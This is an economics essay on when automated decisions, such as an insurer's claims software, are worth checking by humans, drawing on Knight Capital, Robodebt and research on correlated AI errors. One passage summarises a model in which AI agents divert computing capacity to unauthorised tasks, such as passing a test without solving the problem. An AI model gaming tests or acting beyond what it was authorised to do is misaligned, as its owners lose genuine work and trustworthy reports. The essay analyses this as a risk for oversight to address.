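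Cyber losses have similar tails. Chen and Wang cite earlier estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find over 150 events with more than one victim in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Its fitted exponent is equivalent to an α of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds almost twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the mean is infinite.

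That estimate is uncertain, partly because Henderson and colleagues measured events by the number of victims, as a stand-in for dollars. Two distributions with thinner tails also fitted slightly better than the pure power law, though not significantly so. The researchers estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in the data will happen about once in 206 years, but the standard deviation of that figure is 621 years.

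Nobody seems to have published a tail exponent for AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use while the largest losses grow. Its examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. It concludes only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed". *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorts 10,037 public cyber incidents into types of loss that an AI agent might cause, but does not estimate how often agents would cause them.

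### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Some errors become more expensive the longer they run. The best-documented case is the trading firm Knight Capital, which Srivastava and Sah use as their example. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

In late July 2012, a Knight technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market, and missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function, unused since 2003, that was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the function that counted the shares and never retested the rest. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with a signal meant for the new code. On the eighth server, the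 signal started the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares.

Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million, somewhat above the $440 million that Srivastava and Sah used. That is about $10 million a minute, so if the loss grew steadily, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million.

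Senior staff watched a large position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. At the average pace, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, lagged in heavy trading and gave no automatic alerts. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run the old function too.

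Reviewing the customers' orders would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with them. The trades came too fast for anyone to review, at about 1,500 a second. According to the SEC, a second look at the installation could have prevented the whole event. That check would have reviewed one change to the software, so a review rate that counts decisions would not include it.

Knight's history gave little indication of how large a loss it could suffer. In October 2011, a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved without asking whether other systems could fail in a similar way. The next loss was about 60 times as large. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that it pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The fine, which the SEC (2013) announced in October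 2013, was less than 3% of the loss.

### When the average is infinite

If α is 1 or less, the expected loss that a review prevents (pdL) is infinite for every claim. The break-even rule then justifies review at any price, even if the software rarely errs and reviewers catch few of its errors. It also justifies a second and a third review. Chen and Wang illustrate the problem with the St. Petersburg paradox, a lottery that pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

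The economist Martin Weitzman drew a similar conclusion about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that people who estimate a risk from limited data can't be sure how variable it is. Allowing for this uncertainty can give their forecast a heavy tail even if the risk itself has a thin one. Weitzman also assumes that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these imply that a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth an unlimited sacrifice today. Weitzman took this as a warning about cost-benefit analysis and did not propose that society spend everything it has.

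William Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) objects that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires the value people place on consumption to rise without limit as consumption nears zero. People would then pay almost any amount to avoid a tiny chance of catastrophe, which they plainly don't do. Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) puts a limit on that value, which makes willingness to pay finite. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

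These objections count against the second idea. The first idea is the one that matters to an insurer, because its 100 errors can't rule out an infinite mean even if the true mean is $1,500. But an insurer has a simpler reply than a climate economist does, since most of its losses are capped.

### Ceilings, scenarios and pooled records

Cirillo and Taleb start from the observation that a bank worth $10 billion is equally ruined by a loss of $10 billion or $15 billion. With a ceiling H, the mean must be finite, even if the data look as though it isn't. They call it the shadow mean, because a firm that has never had a loss near the ceiling can't see it in the data. To calculate it, they convert each loss y into

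z = ℓ − H ln[(H − y)/(H − ℓ)]

where ℓ is the smallest loss. This leaves small losses almost unchanged and stretches those near the ceiling towards infinity. They fit an ordinary unbounded tail to z, then convert back to dollars and take the average.

Using Moscadelli's estimates for trading and sales, and a ceiling of 100 billion, they calculated that the average of the worst 1% of losses was almost nine times the median Moscadelli had used instead. For corporate finance, halving the ceiling reduced the average by only 13%, so a rough estimate of the ceiling, H, may be enough. The result also depends on how a firm applies the ceiling. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) show that simply cutting the distribution off at H gives a higher mean than their smooth conversion does, particularly when α is below 1.

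Suppose the insurer's exponent were 0.8 instead of 1.2, with the same $250 minimum, and each loss were capped at a ceiling. Expected severity would be about $5,600 with a $1 million ceiling and $15,500 with a $100 million ceiling. Even if the insurer didn't know which ceiling was right, every claim would be worth reviewing, because both figures exceed society's break-even severity of $5,000 for low-risk claims.

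A bank's own value limits what the bank can lose, but not what its customers and others can lose. Cirillo and Taleb leave out the losses to others. A calculation of the socially optimal amount of review must include them, so it requires a ceiling on the harm itself, such as the largest possible wrong payment.

When a firm can't estimate a loss distribution from its data, it can use a stress scenario, which describes a severe but possible failure and what it would cost. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports expected, stressed and tail losses separately, and gives a tail figure only if a defensible loss distribution supports it. A scenario has no probability, so the insurer can't put it directly into the break-even rule. It can instead use the rule to calculate how likely the scenario would have to be for review to be worthwhile. For an error costing $10 million, a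 $5 review with a detection rate of 0.6 is worthwhile if the chance of that error is above one in 1.2 million. People may be able to judge whether a particular kind of claim is riskier than that, even if they can't give a probability.

Another option is to borrow a loss distribution from a similar activity and adjust it. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with known losses from older machinery and adds a small probability ε of a loss drawn from a much heavier-tailed distribution. Experts choose an initial ε, which is revised once there are enough data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) likewise says that AI catastrophes can be estimated only by analogy, for instance with cloud outages or faulty software updates.

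The experts' choice of ε can determine whether review is worthwhile. Suppose ordinary errors cost the insurer's policyholders and others $800 on average, and a catastrophic one costs $700,000. If one error in 1,000 is catastrophic, the average error costs about $1,500 and medium-risk claims are worth reviewing. The reviews break even when one error in 21,000 is catastrophic. To be 95% confident that catastrophes are rarer than that, the insurer would need to observe about 63,000 errors without one, which would take more than six years.

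Firms can estimate the mean loss per error precisely sooner by pooling their records. With 100 errors from a Pareto distribution, one insurer would have a 95% interval for the mean of $825 to infinity. If 100 insurers each contributed 100 errors from the same distribution, the interval would narrow to roughly $1,370 to $1,670. But pooling assumes that the firms' losses have the same tail, and a firm with unusual customers or software may learn little from the others.

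Insurance normally works because the average of many independent losses is more predictable than any one of them. Chen, Embrechts and Wang find in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) that this advantage disappears when the mean loss is infinite, and that firms facing such losses would not choose to share them with one another. These firms can still gain from sharing information about their losses.

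### Whether a heavy tail calls for more review

It is tempting to conclude that if a few errors are disastrous, people should check more decisions. For the insurer, the opposite can be true. Suppose it can tell from each file how much an error would cost, perhaps from the size of the bill, and that the software errs and reviewers catch errors equally often at every size. Society's break-even rule then says to review

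- every high-risk claim
- medium-risk claims on which an error would cost more than $833
- low-risk claims on which an error would cost more than $5,000

This comes to about 187,000 claims, which lowers the review rate from 40% to 19% and the annual cost to everyone from $8.9 million to $7.9 million. The heavy tail has made choosing the right claims both more important and cheaper. Most medium-risk claims are too small to be worth reviewing, while about 16,000 low-risk claims are large enough.

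A firm that assigned review purely by the worst case would ignore p and might spend its reviewers' time on huge claims that the software almost never gets wrong. The break-even rule avoids this, but it requires the firm to know in advance how severe an error would be. For example, a claim for a cheap test can look trivial even if the test would have found a cancer.

Reviewers must also be able to recognise the worst errors. If they caught 60% of ordinary errors but none of the worst 1%, reviewing a medium-risk claim would prevent an average loss of $4.82, the same figure the insurer reached by leaving the worst errors out of its estimate. In that case the insurer would be right to drop the reviews, because they would prevent none of the losses it had overlooked. But the review would pay for itself if reviewers caught just one in forty of the worst errors.

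The worst errors may well be harder to catch. Knight's customers had placed normal orders, so a reviewer checking those orders would have seen nothing wrong. If a claim file lacks a crucial test result, a reviewer who reads only the file will probably make the same mistake as the software. A firm could test this by planting some severe errors among the files and measuring their detection rate separately.

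A limit on transaction size works even if nobody recognises the error. Suppose the insurer's errors were all wrongful payments, and it could hold back any payment over $10,000 long enough to be sure of recovering the money if the payment was a mistake. Average severity would fall from $1,500 to about $900. Without any review, this would save society $6.0 million a year before the cost of the delays, almost as much as the $6.1 million net saving from reviewing all high-risk and medium-risk claims. If claims are spread across sizes in the same way as errors, the limit would delay about 12,000 payments a year, so it would be worthwhile if each delay cost less than about $500.

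A limit also reduces the value of review. With a $10,000 limit, reviewing a medium-risk claim is worth $5.41, which barely covers its cost. With a limit below about $5,800, reviewing the claim is not worthwhile.

The limit has to apply to whatever makes the loss large. An automatic stop at its $2 million position limit might have saved Knight, but a cap on each order would not have, because the loss came from millions of trades. A cap on payments would not help a patient who is wrongly refused an operation, because the harm isn't limited by the size of the bill. For expensive or urgent treatment, the insurer would have to have a person review every refusal before issuing it, or not let the software refuse at all.

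## Errors that many decisions share

A catastrophe can also consist of thousands of ordinary errors with the same cause, which engineers call common-mode errors. If an update drops one drug from the insurer's list of covered treatments, the software refuses every claim for that drug until somebody notices. The break-even rule applies to one claim at a time, so it doesn't account for a fault that affects many claims.

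### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose each of the insurer's 1,000,000 decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 10,000, whether or not they have anything to do with each other. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the yearly count tends to be from that average, is the square root of

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)φ]

where n is the number of decisions and φ is the correlation between errors in any two of them. With independent errors, φ is zero and the standard deviation is about 99. With φ at 0.001, it is about 3,150.

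With a correlation that small, if one decision is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too rises only from 1% to 1.1%. The software would produce roughly this correlation if it made 9,000 errors a year in nine years out of ten, and 19,000 in the tenth because of a fault.

Without review, the expected loss is $15 million a year whether errors are independent or correlated, so correlation alone doesn't change which claims are worth reviewing. Correlation matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose the insurer's complaints staff can handle 15,000 errors a year, and each error beyond that costs society an extra $5,000 because patients wait months for a correction. Independent errors would practically never reach 15,000, which is 50 standard deviations above the average. But if errors are correlated and one year in ten has 19,000 of them, that year would cost an extra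 $20 million, or $2 million a year on average.

### What one catch can reveal

When a reviewer catches an error that belongs to a larger fault, the insurer can repair the software as well as the claim. If the fault spoils a share s of decisions, n random checks find at least one of its errors with probability

1 − (1 − sd)^n

If s is 0.5% and d is 0.6, then 1,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding the fault. The checks cost $5,000, and the fault would cost society $7.5 million if it ran for a year.

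This makes some checks worthwhile even among the 600,000 low-risk claims, which the break-even rule would leave alone. Suppose a fault that affects only those claims appears about once in ten years, and the insurer repairs it as soon as a reviewer catches one of its errors. Let h be the yearly chance of a fault, N the number of claims and m the number of random checks a year. The fault causes losses of NsL a year and runs for an average of 1/(sdm) years, so the expected yearly loss is

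hNL/(dm)

The size of the fault cancels out, because a smaller fault takes longer to find but does its harm more slowly. Adding the cost of the checks and minimising the total gives

m = √[hNL/(dc)]

or about 5,500 checks a year, just under 1% of the low-risk claims. The insurer, which counts only $600 per error, would choose about 3,500. Neither answer is all or nothing, because each additional check only brings the discovery forward by a little. Twice as many claims would need only 41% more checks.

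The formula assumes that catching one of the fault's errors stops the fault, which is optimistic. If 1% of decisions are wrong for unrelated reasons, 1,000 random checks find about six ordinary errors along with three from the fault, and nothing in the files shows which are which. A reviewer who only corrects the errors saves $1,500 per file, but the fault keeps running. To stop it, someone has to ask whether the errors have a common cause, which nobody at Knight Capital did with the 97 e-mails.

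### Blind spots that reviewers share

Reviewers may also be unable to see the fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they share the software's blind spot, perhaps because they work from the same faulty list of treatments. The chance that 1,000 checks find the fault then falls from 95% to 76%. Making 10,000 checks raises it to 80%, and further checks of the same kind can't raise it higher. Phoning a few patients whose claims the software refused might still reveal the fault.

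Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for this problem. Karl Fleming proposed it in *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems* (1975). The model splits a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a share β that disables its backups at the same time. If two components each fail with a small probability q, both fail with a probability of about

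βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If two components each fail 1% of the time (q) and have no common failures, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If 10% of each component's failures are common to both (β), they fail together about eleven times as often. Adding a third component would make the chance of all of them failing independently negligible, but it would not change the rate of common failures.

The model treats all cases alike, although some are harder than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, allows for this when he analyses AI systems that write software and check it. Let b be the chance that the first system gets a particular case wrong, and t the chance that the checker misses that error. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

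E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for the checker.

Suppose a tenth of the insurer's medium-risk claims are hard. The software gets 5.5% of those wrong, and reviewers miss 85% of the errors. On the other claims, the software gets 0.5% wrong and reviewers miss 35% of the errors. The software's average error rate is still 1% and the reviewers' average miss rate is still 40%, but reviewers now catch only 37.5% of the software's errors, because most of those errors are in the hard claims. This reduces the value of a review from $9 to $5.63.

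Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the system's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. Here it misses 62.5% of the system's errors and 40% of the planted ones, a ratio of 1.56, where 1 would indicate independence. An insurer that planted errors evenly across its claims would measure a detection rate of 60%, although its reviewers catch only 37.5% of the system's own errors.

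### Programs and models that fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. This works well if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All 27 passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases.

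Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They attributed the shared failures to people's tendency to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work separately.

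Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tested 48 programs, written by a range of models in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake.

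Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three failed 419 times, because two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one.

Language models share mistakes outside programming too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. One pair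 from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, a majority vote fails when most models choose the same wrong answer. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

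Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what happens when one model marks another's work. They measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Nine models then judged the written answers of others without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The link was weaker but still significant after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of a smaller sibling's answers correct and 67% of a rival's, although the rival was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

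Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their data, like Kim's, come from models that are now much less capable than the best available, so the size of the effect may have changed. But the trend they report gives no reason to expect better models to make more independent mistakes.

### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI can be a useful reviewer even if its errors are correlated with the first's, because it may be so cheap that catching even some errors is worthwhile. Suppose the insurer gives its medium-risk claims to a second AI that is also wrong 1% of the time and costs almost nothing to run, and people review only the claims on which the two systems disagree. The reviewers still catch 60% of errors and never overturn a correct decision.

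| Check on the medium-risk claims | Errors left | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | $4.5 million |
| People review every claim | 1,200 | $3.3 million |
| Second AI, β = 10% | 1,400 | $2.1 million |
| Second AI, β = 50% | 2,100 | $3.2 million |
| Second AI, β = 80% | 2,640 | $4.0 million |

The second AI always leaves more errors than full human review, but it is cheaper for society as long as β is below about 55%. The insurer can't use the leaderboard studies to determine whether its β is below that threshold. Those studies mostly measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but two systems that can only pay or refuse a claim always agree when both are wrong. The insurer needs to know how often the second AI repeats the software's mistakes, and can measure this by testing the second AI on claims that the software is known to have decided wrongly.

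The errors that remain are also the most dangerous to leave, since a fault shared by both systems produces no disagreements. Reviewers therefore have to check a random sample of the claims on which the systems agree. The reviewers need to form their own view before seeing the software's answer, or they will defer to it and their errors will be correlated with its errors too.

Using a similar AI to estimate the error rate would be riskier still. If the AI repeated half of the software's mistakes, it would halve the estimated error rate for medium-risk claims. A firm following the social rule would then wrongly stop reviewing those claims, as it would if its risk scores were too low.

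### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

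The rule was income averaging, which took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year, although benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in six months of work, then had no income and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gave her $500 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits, even though everything she had reported was true. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry said in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time jobs.

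Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says Robodebt differed from earlier uses of algorithms to find overpayments because it lacked human oversight, relying solely on matching welfare and tax records. Recipients had to check the debts themselves. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that didn't explain how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no phone number. The inquiry heard evidence that the welfare agency refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements.

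A few human checks could have exposed the fault. If averaging produced a wrong debt in half of all cases, and reviewers noticed 60% of those, ten random checks would have had a 97% chance of finding it. But officials had warned about the method before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services said in January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law, the legal journal LSJ reports. The proposal that went to cabinet didn't disclose how the scheme would use averaging, and the inquiry found the proposal misleading. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years.

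Finding a fault therefore does little good if the organisation doesn't act on it, and the government had a financial reason not to. Wrongful debts brought in money, so correcting them looked like a loss in the government's accounts. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government changed course only after a court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. It agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. It also cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, according to a summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

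The kind of check would also have mattered. An employee who confirmed that the software had averaged each income correctly would have approved every debt, because the arithmetic was right even though the rule was wrong. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. AI systems that check software against a specification have the same limitation, according to Ghanem. They can't detect a mistake in the specification itself, so he leaves that task to the people responsible for it.

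### Faults that spread across firms

If many firms buy the same software, one fault can affect all of them at once. Suppose ten insurers like the invented one share a supplier, which repairs a fault for all of them whenever one finds it. By the earlier formula, the best total for society is about 17,000 random checks of low-risk claims a year, or 1,700 per firm. But each firm counts only its own $600 per error and benefits from the others' checks for free. If all ten act in their own interest, they make about 3,500 checks between them, the same number one firm would make alone.

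People can also lose their second chance when every firm makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. With 20 employers choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the jobs, so the difference may not all be due to error.

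Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that shared software can make decisions worse on average even when it works as intended. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. Under fairly general conditions, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms would choose, even though together they would hire better people if neither used it.

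The proof depends on the firm that hires second. If it uses the same algorithm as the first, it gets the second name on a list that may be mistaken. An independent evaluator would instead pick their own favorite from the remaining candidates, who is better on average if both methods are equally accurate. A firm therefore prefers the algorithm only when it is somewhat more accurate than the evaluator. When it is only just accurate enough, a firm that adopts it gains almost nothing but harms its competitor, because choosing more accurately leaves weaker candidates for the other firm.

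How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In another of Kim's simulations, the best AI-based option for employers was for each to use one of the latest models, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also depends on firms competing for the same candidates, whereas insurers don't compete to decide the same claim.

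Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents expose them to a shared risk. An agent can divert computing capacity from useful work to a task its owner didn't authorise, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity all agents divert, the more likely it is that a shared loss will destroy part of the economy's output. Owners can pay for verification, which makes diversion less rewarding for the agent, but each owner assumes that its own choices don't affect the shared risk.

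Pinter finds that owners don't always verify too little. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, so the firms want more workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which pushes the agents back towards diversion and undoes part of the gain. Without a common risk, society would be better off if all firms verified slightly less than they choose to. When there is a common risk, extra verification also makes the common loss less likely, and that benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

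When firms move some spending from AI capacity to verification, they have less capacity, but their agents divert less of it, so useful output stays about the same while the common risk falls. A small coordinated shift of this kind raises welfare compared with what firms would choose for themselves. For insurers, the nearest equivalent would be to automate slightly fewer claims and check the automated ones more thoroughly.

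The analogy is loose, because Pinter's verification changes what an agent tries to do, while a claims reviewer corrects mistakes afterwards. The model also does not establish how large the gain would be. To get plausible numbers, Pinter asked four language models to assess a hypothetical group of software firms. Their central estimates implied a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year, though two of their more adverse scenarios implied about 68% and 83%.

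## Errors that surface years later

So far, the insurer has paid for each error as soon as it happened. But a patient may learn only years later that a scan the software refused would have found a tumour, and a lawsuit can take several years more. By then, the manager who decided how many claims to review may have another job. Let i be the yearly discount rate, a the manager's yearly chance of leaving, and t the number of years before the loss arrives. The manager then counts the loss from an error as

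L × [(1 − a)/(1 + i)]^t

Suppose a $1,500 loss arrives after five years, the discount rate is 12% and the manager has a 15% chance of leaving each year. The loss then counts as $378 to the manager, and reviewing a medium-risk claim looks worth $2.27, less than half its $5 cost. At a social discount rate of 3%, with no allowance for departure, the loss counts as $1,294 and the review is worth $7.76. Both calculations assume the insurer bears the full $1,500 loss, so the difference comes entirely from the discount rate and the allowance for departure.

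| Years until the loss arrives | Value of the review to society (3%) | To the firm (12%) | To the manager (12%, and may leave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 2 | $8.48 | $7.17 | $5.18 |
| 5 | $7.76 | $5.11 | $2.27 |
| 10 | $6.70 | $2.90 | $0.57 |

Society would pay for medium-risk review if the loss from an error arrived within about 20 years. The firm would pay for it if the loss arrived within about five years, and the manager if it arrived within about two. If the delay is five years and the manager drops the review, society loses about $830,000 a year. High-risk review is less likely to be dropped, because even a manager who counts only the insurer's own $600 per error would keep it for delays of up to about five years.

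### Discounting and short-termism

It is reasonable for the insurer to discount future losses, because money it doesn't spend on review can earn a return elsewhere. A $5 review that prevents an average loss of $9 five years later returns 12.5% a year. The review is barely worthwhile if the insurer can earn 12% on equally risky investments, and skipping it is financially sound if the insurer can earn 15%. The manager's chance of leaving raises the return the manager demands from 12% to 32% a year. That increase is short-termism in the strict sense, because the loss still arrives even if the manager has left.

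Even a 12% discount rate may be too high. Investors demand high returns from a business partly because its profits fall in a recession, whereas a wrongful refusal probably costs about the same in good years and bad. Finance theory implies that such a loss should be discounted at a rate closer to the interest on safe bonds. The social discount rate is also open to dispute. The US government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis used both 3% and 7%, but even at 7% the review would be worth $6.42.

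Many firms require investments to return more than their cost of capital. *Sticky Discount Rates* quotes the software company Intuit, which in 2014 estimated its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% and set its minimum return at 15%. The insurer's five-year review would pass at 9.5% and fail at 15%. Firms are also slow to change these thresholds. Gormsen and Huber found that a firm moves its discount rate by only 0.25 percentage points for each point its cost of capital moves, according to NBER's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*. A high threshold may partly be a defence against over-optimistic forecasts, so it doesn't prove that managers are impatient.

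Longer time horizons wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the Harvard law professor Mark Roe argues that people often blame short horizons for harm that firms do because others bear the loss. Because the insurer bears only part of the loss, it would skip medium-risk review even if it didn't discount future losses.

### Why managers favour visible savings

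Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows why a well-informed stock market may not correct an impatient manager, even though a firm that stores up losses is worth less. In his model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast future earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by secretly "borrowing" from next year's, for example by cutting spending that would have paid off later. Each further dollar they borrow costs more to repay.

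Managers care about long-run earnings, but also about today's share price, because they will sell some of their shares or may face a takeover. Let w be the fraction they sell and g the weight investors give to current earnings in their forecasts. In equilibrium, managers go on cutting until the return they give up reaches

[(1 + i)/(1 − w)] × (1 + wg/i) − 1

If they sell nothing, the threshold equals the discount rate, and they make no harmful cuts. If the discount rate is 12%, w is 10% and g is 0.1, the threshold rises to 35%. A firm using that threshold would drop the insurer's medium-risk review when the delay is five years.

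Investors in the model know that managers do this and mark down reported earnings accordingly. A manager who refused to cut would still suffer the markdown, and investors would read the lower earnings as weakness. Everyone would be better off if nobody cut, but no manager gains by stopping first.

The result depends on investors not seeing the cuts. They can see whether a company built a factory, but the cost of reviewing claims is included in general expenses. Publishing the review rate would therefore help, though perhaps not enough. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist point out in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* that managers may underinvest even when investors see exactly how much they invest, if investors don't know how much the firm ought to invest. Similarly, an investor who doesn't know how often the software is wrong would struggle to judge whether a published review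 rate of 10% is enough.

### How common short-termism is

Many finance executives admit to the behaviour that Stein describes. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78% said they would give up long-term value for smoother earnings. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 8% would change an accounting assumption. Claims review resembles maintenance because a firm can cut it this quarter without an immediate breakdown.

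Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still match analysts' earnings forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss the forecast by ten cents a share. The project was hypothetical, but executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to turn down a profitable project, so the true figures may be worse.

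*Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, by Asker and colleagues, compares American companies listed on the stock market with private companies of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2011. It reports that private companies invested nearly twice as much and responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities. The difference in responsiveness disappeared for listed companies whose share prices didn't react to earnings news, and it was larger where that reaction was stronger, as a theory of short-termism predicts. The comparison assumes that private firms face less pressure for quick results. It also measures investment in general, so it is only indirect evidence about spending on review.

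Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, doubts that companies widely neglect the long term. Critics have said they do since about 1980, so the harm should be visible by now. Yet US corporate profits were near a post-war high as a share of the economy when he wrote. Shares traded at 28.7 times their average earnings over the business cycle, against a historical median of 16.1, which is hard to reconcile with investors expecting slow growth. Venture capital funds, which could have profited from projects that big companies neglected, had not earned unusually high returns since the early 2000s. Roe (2022), in *Stock Market Short-Termism*, adds that an effect found in one group of firms need not hold for the whole economy, partly because other firms may make the investments that group drops.

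Only the insurer can review its claims before the decisions go out, whereas other firms can take over a research project that one firm neglects. An insurer's high profits are also weak evidence about whether its review is adequate, because a wrongful refusal doesn't reduce profits when the patient bears the cost. Kaplan's figures are evidence against the idea that American business as a whole is short-sighted, but they don't show whether a claims manager with a yearly budget is.

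### Michigan's unemployment claims

Michigan paid for its automated errors about a decade after making them. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency bought MiDAS, a $52 million system that began automatically accusing people of fraud and penalizing them in October 2013. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

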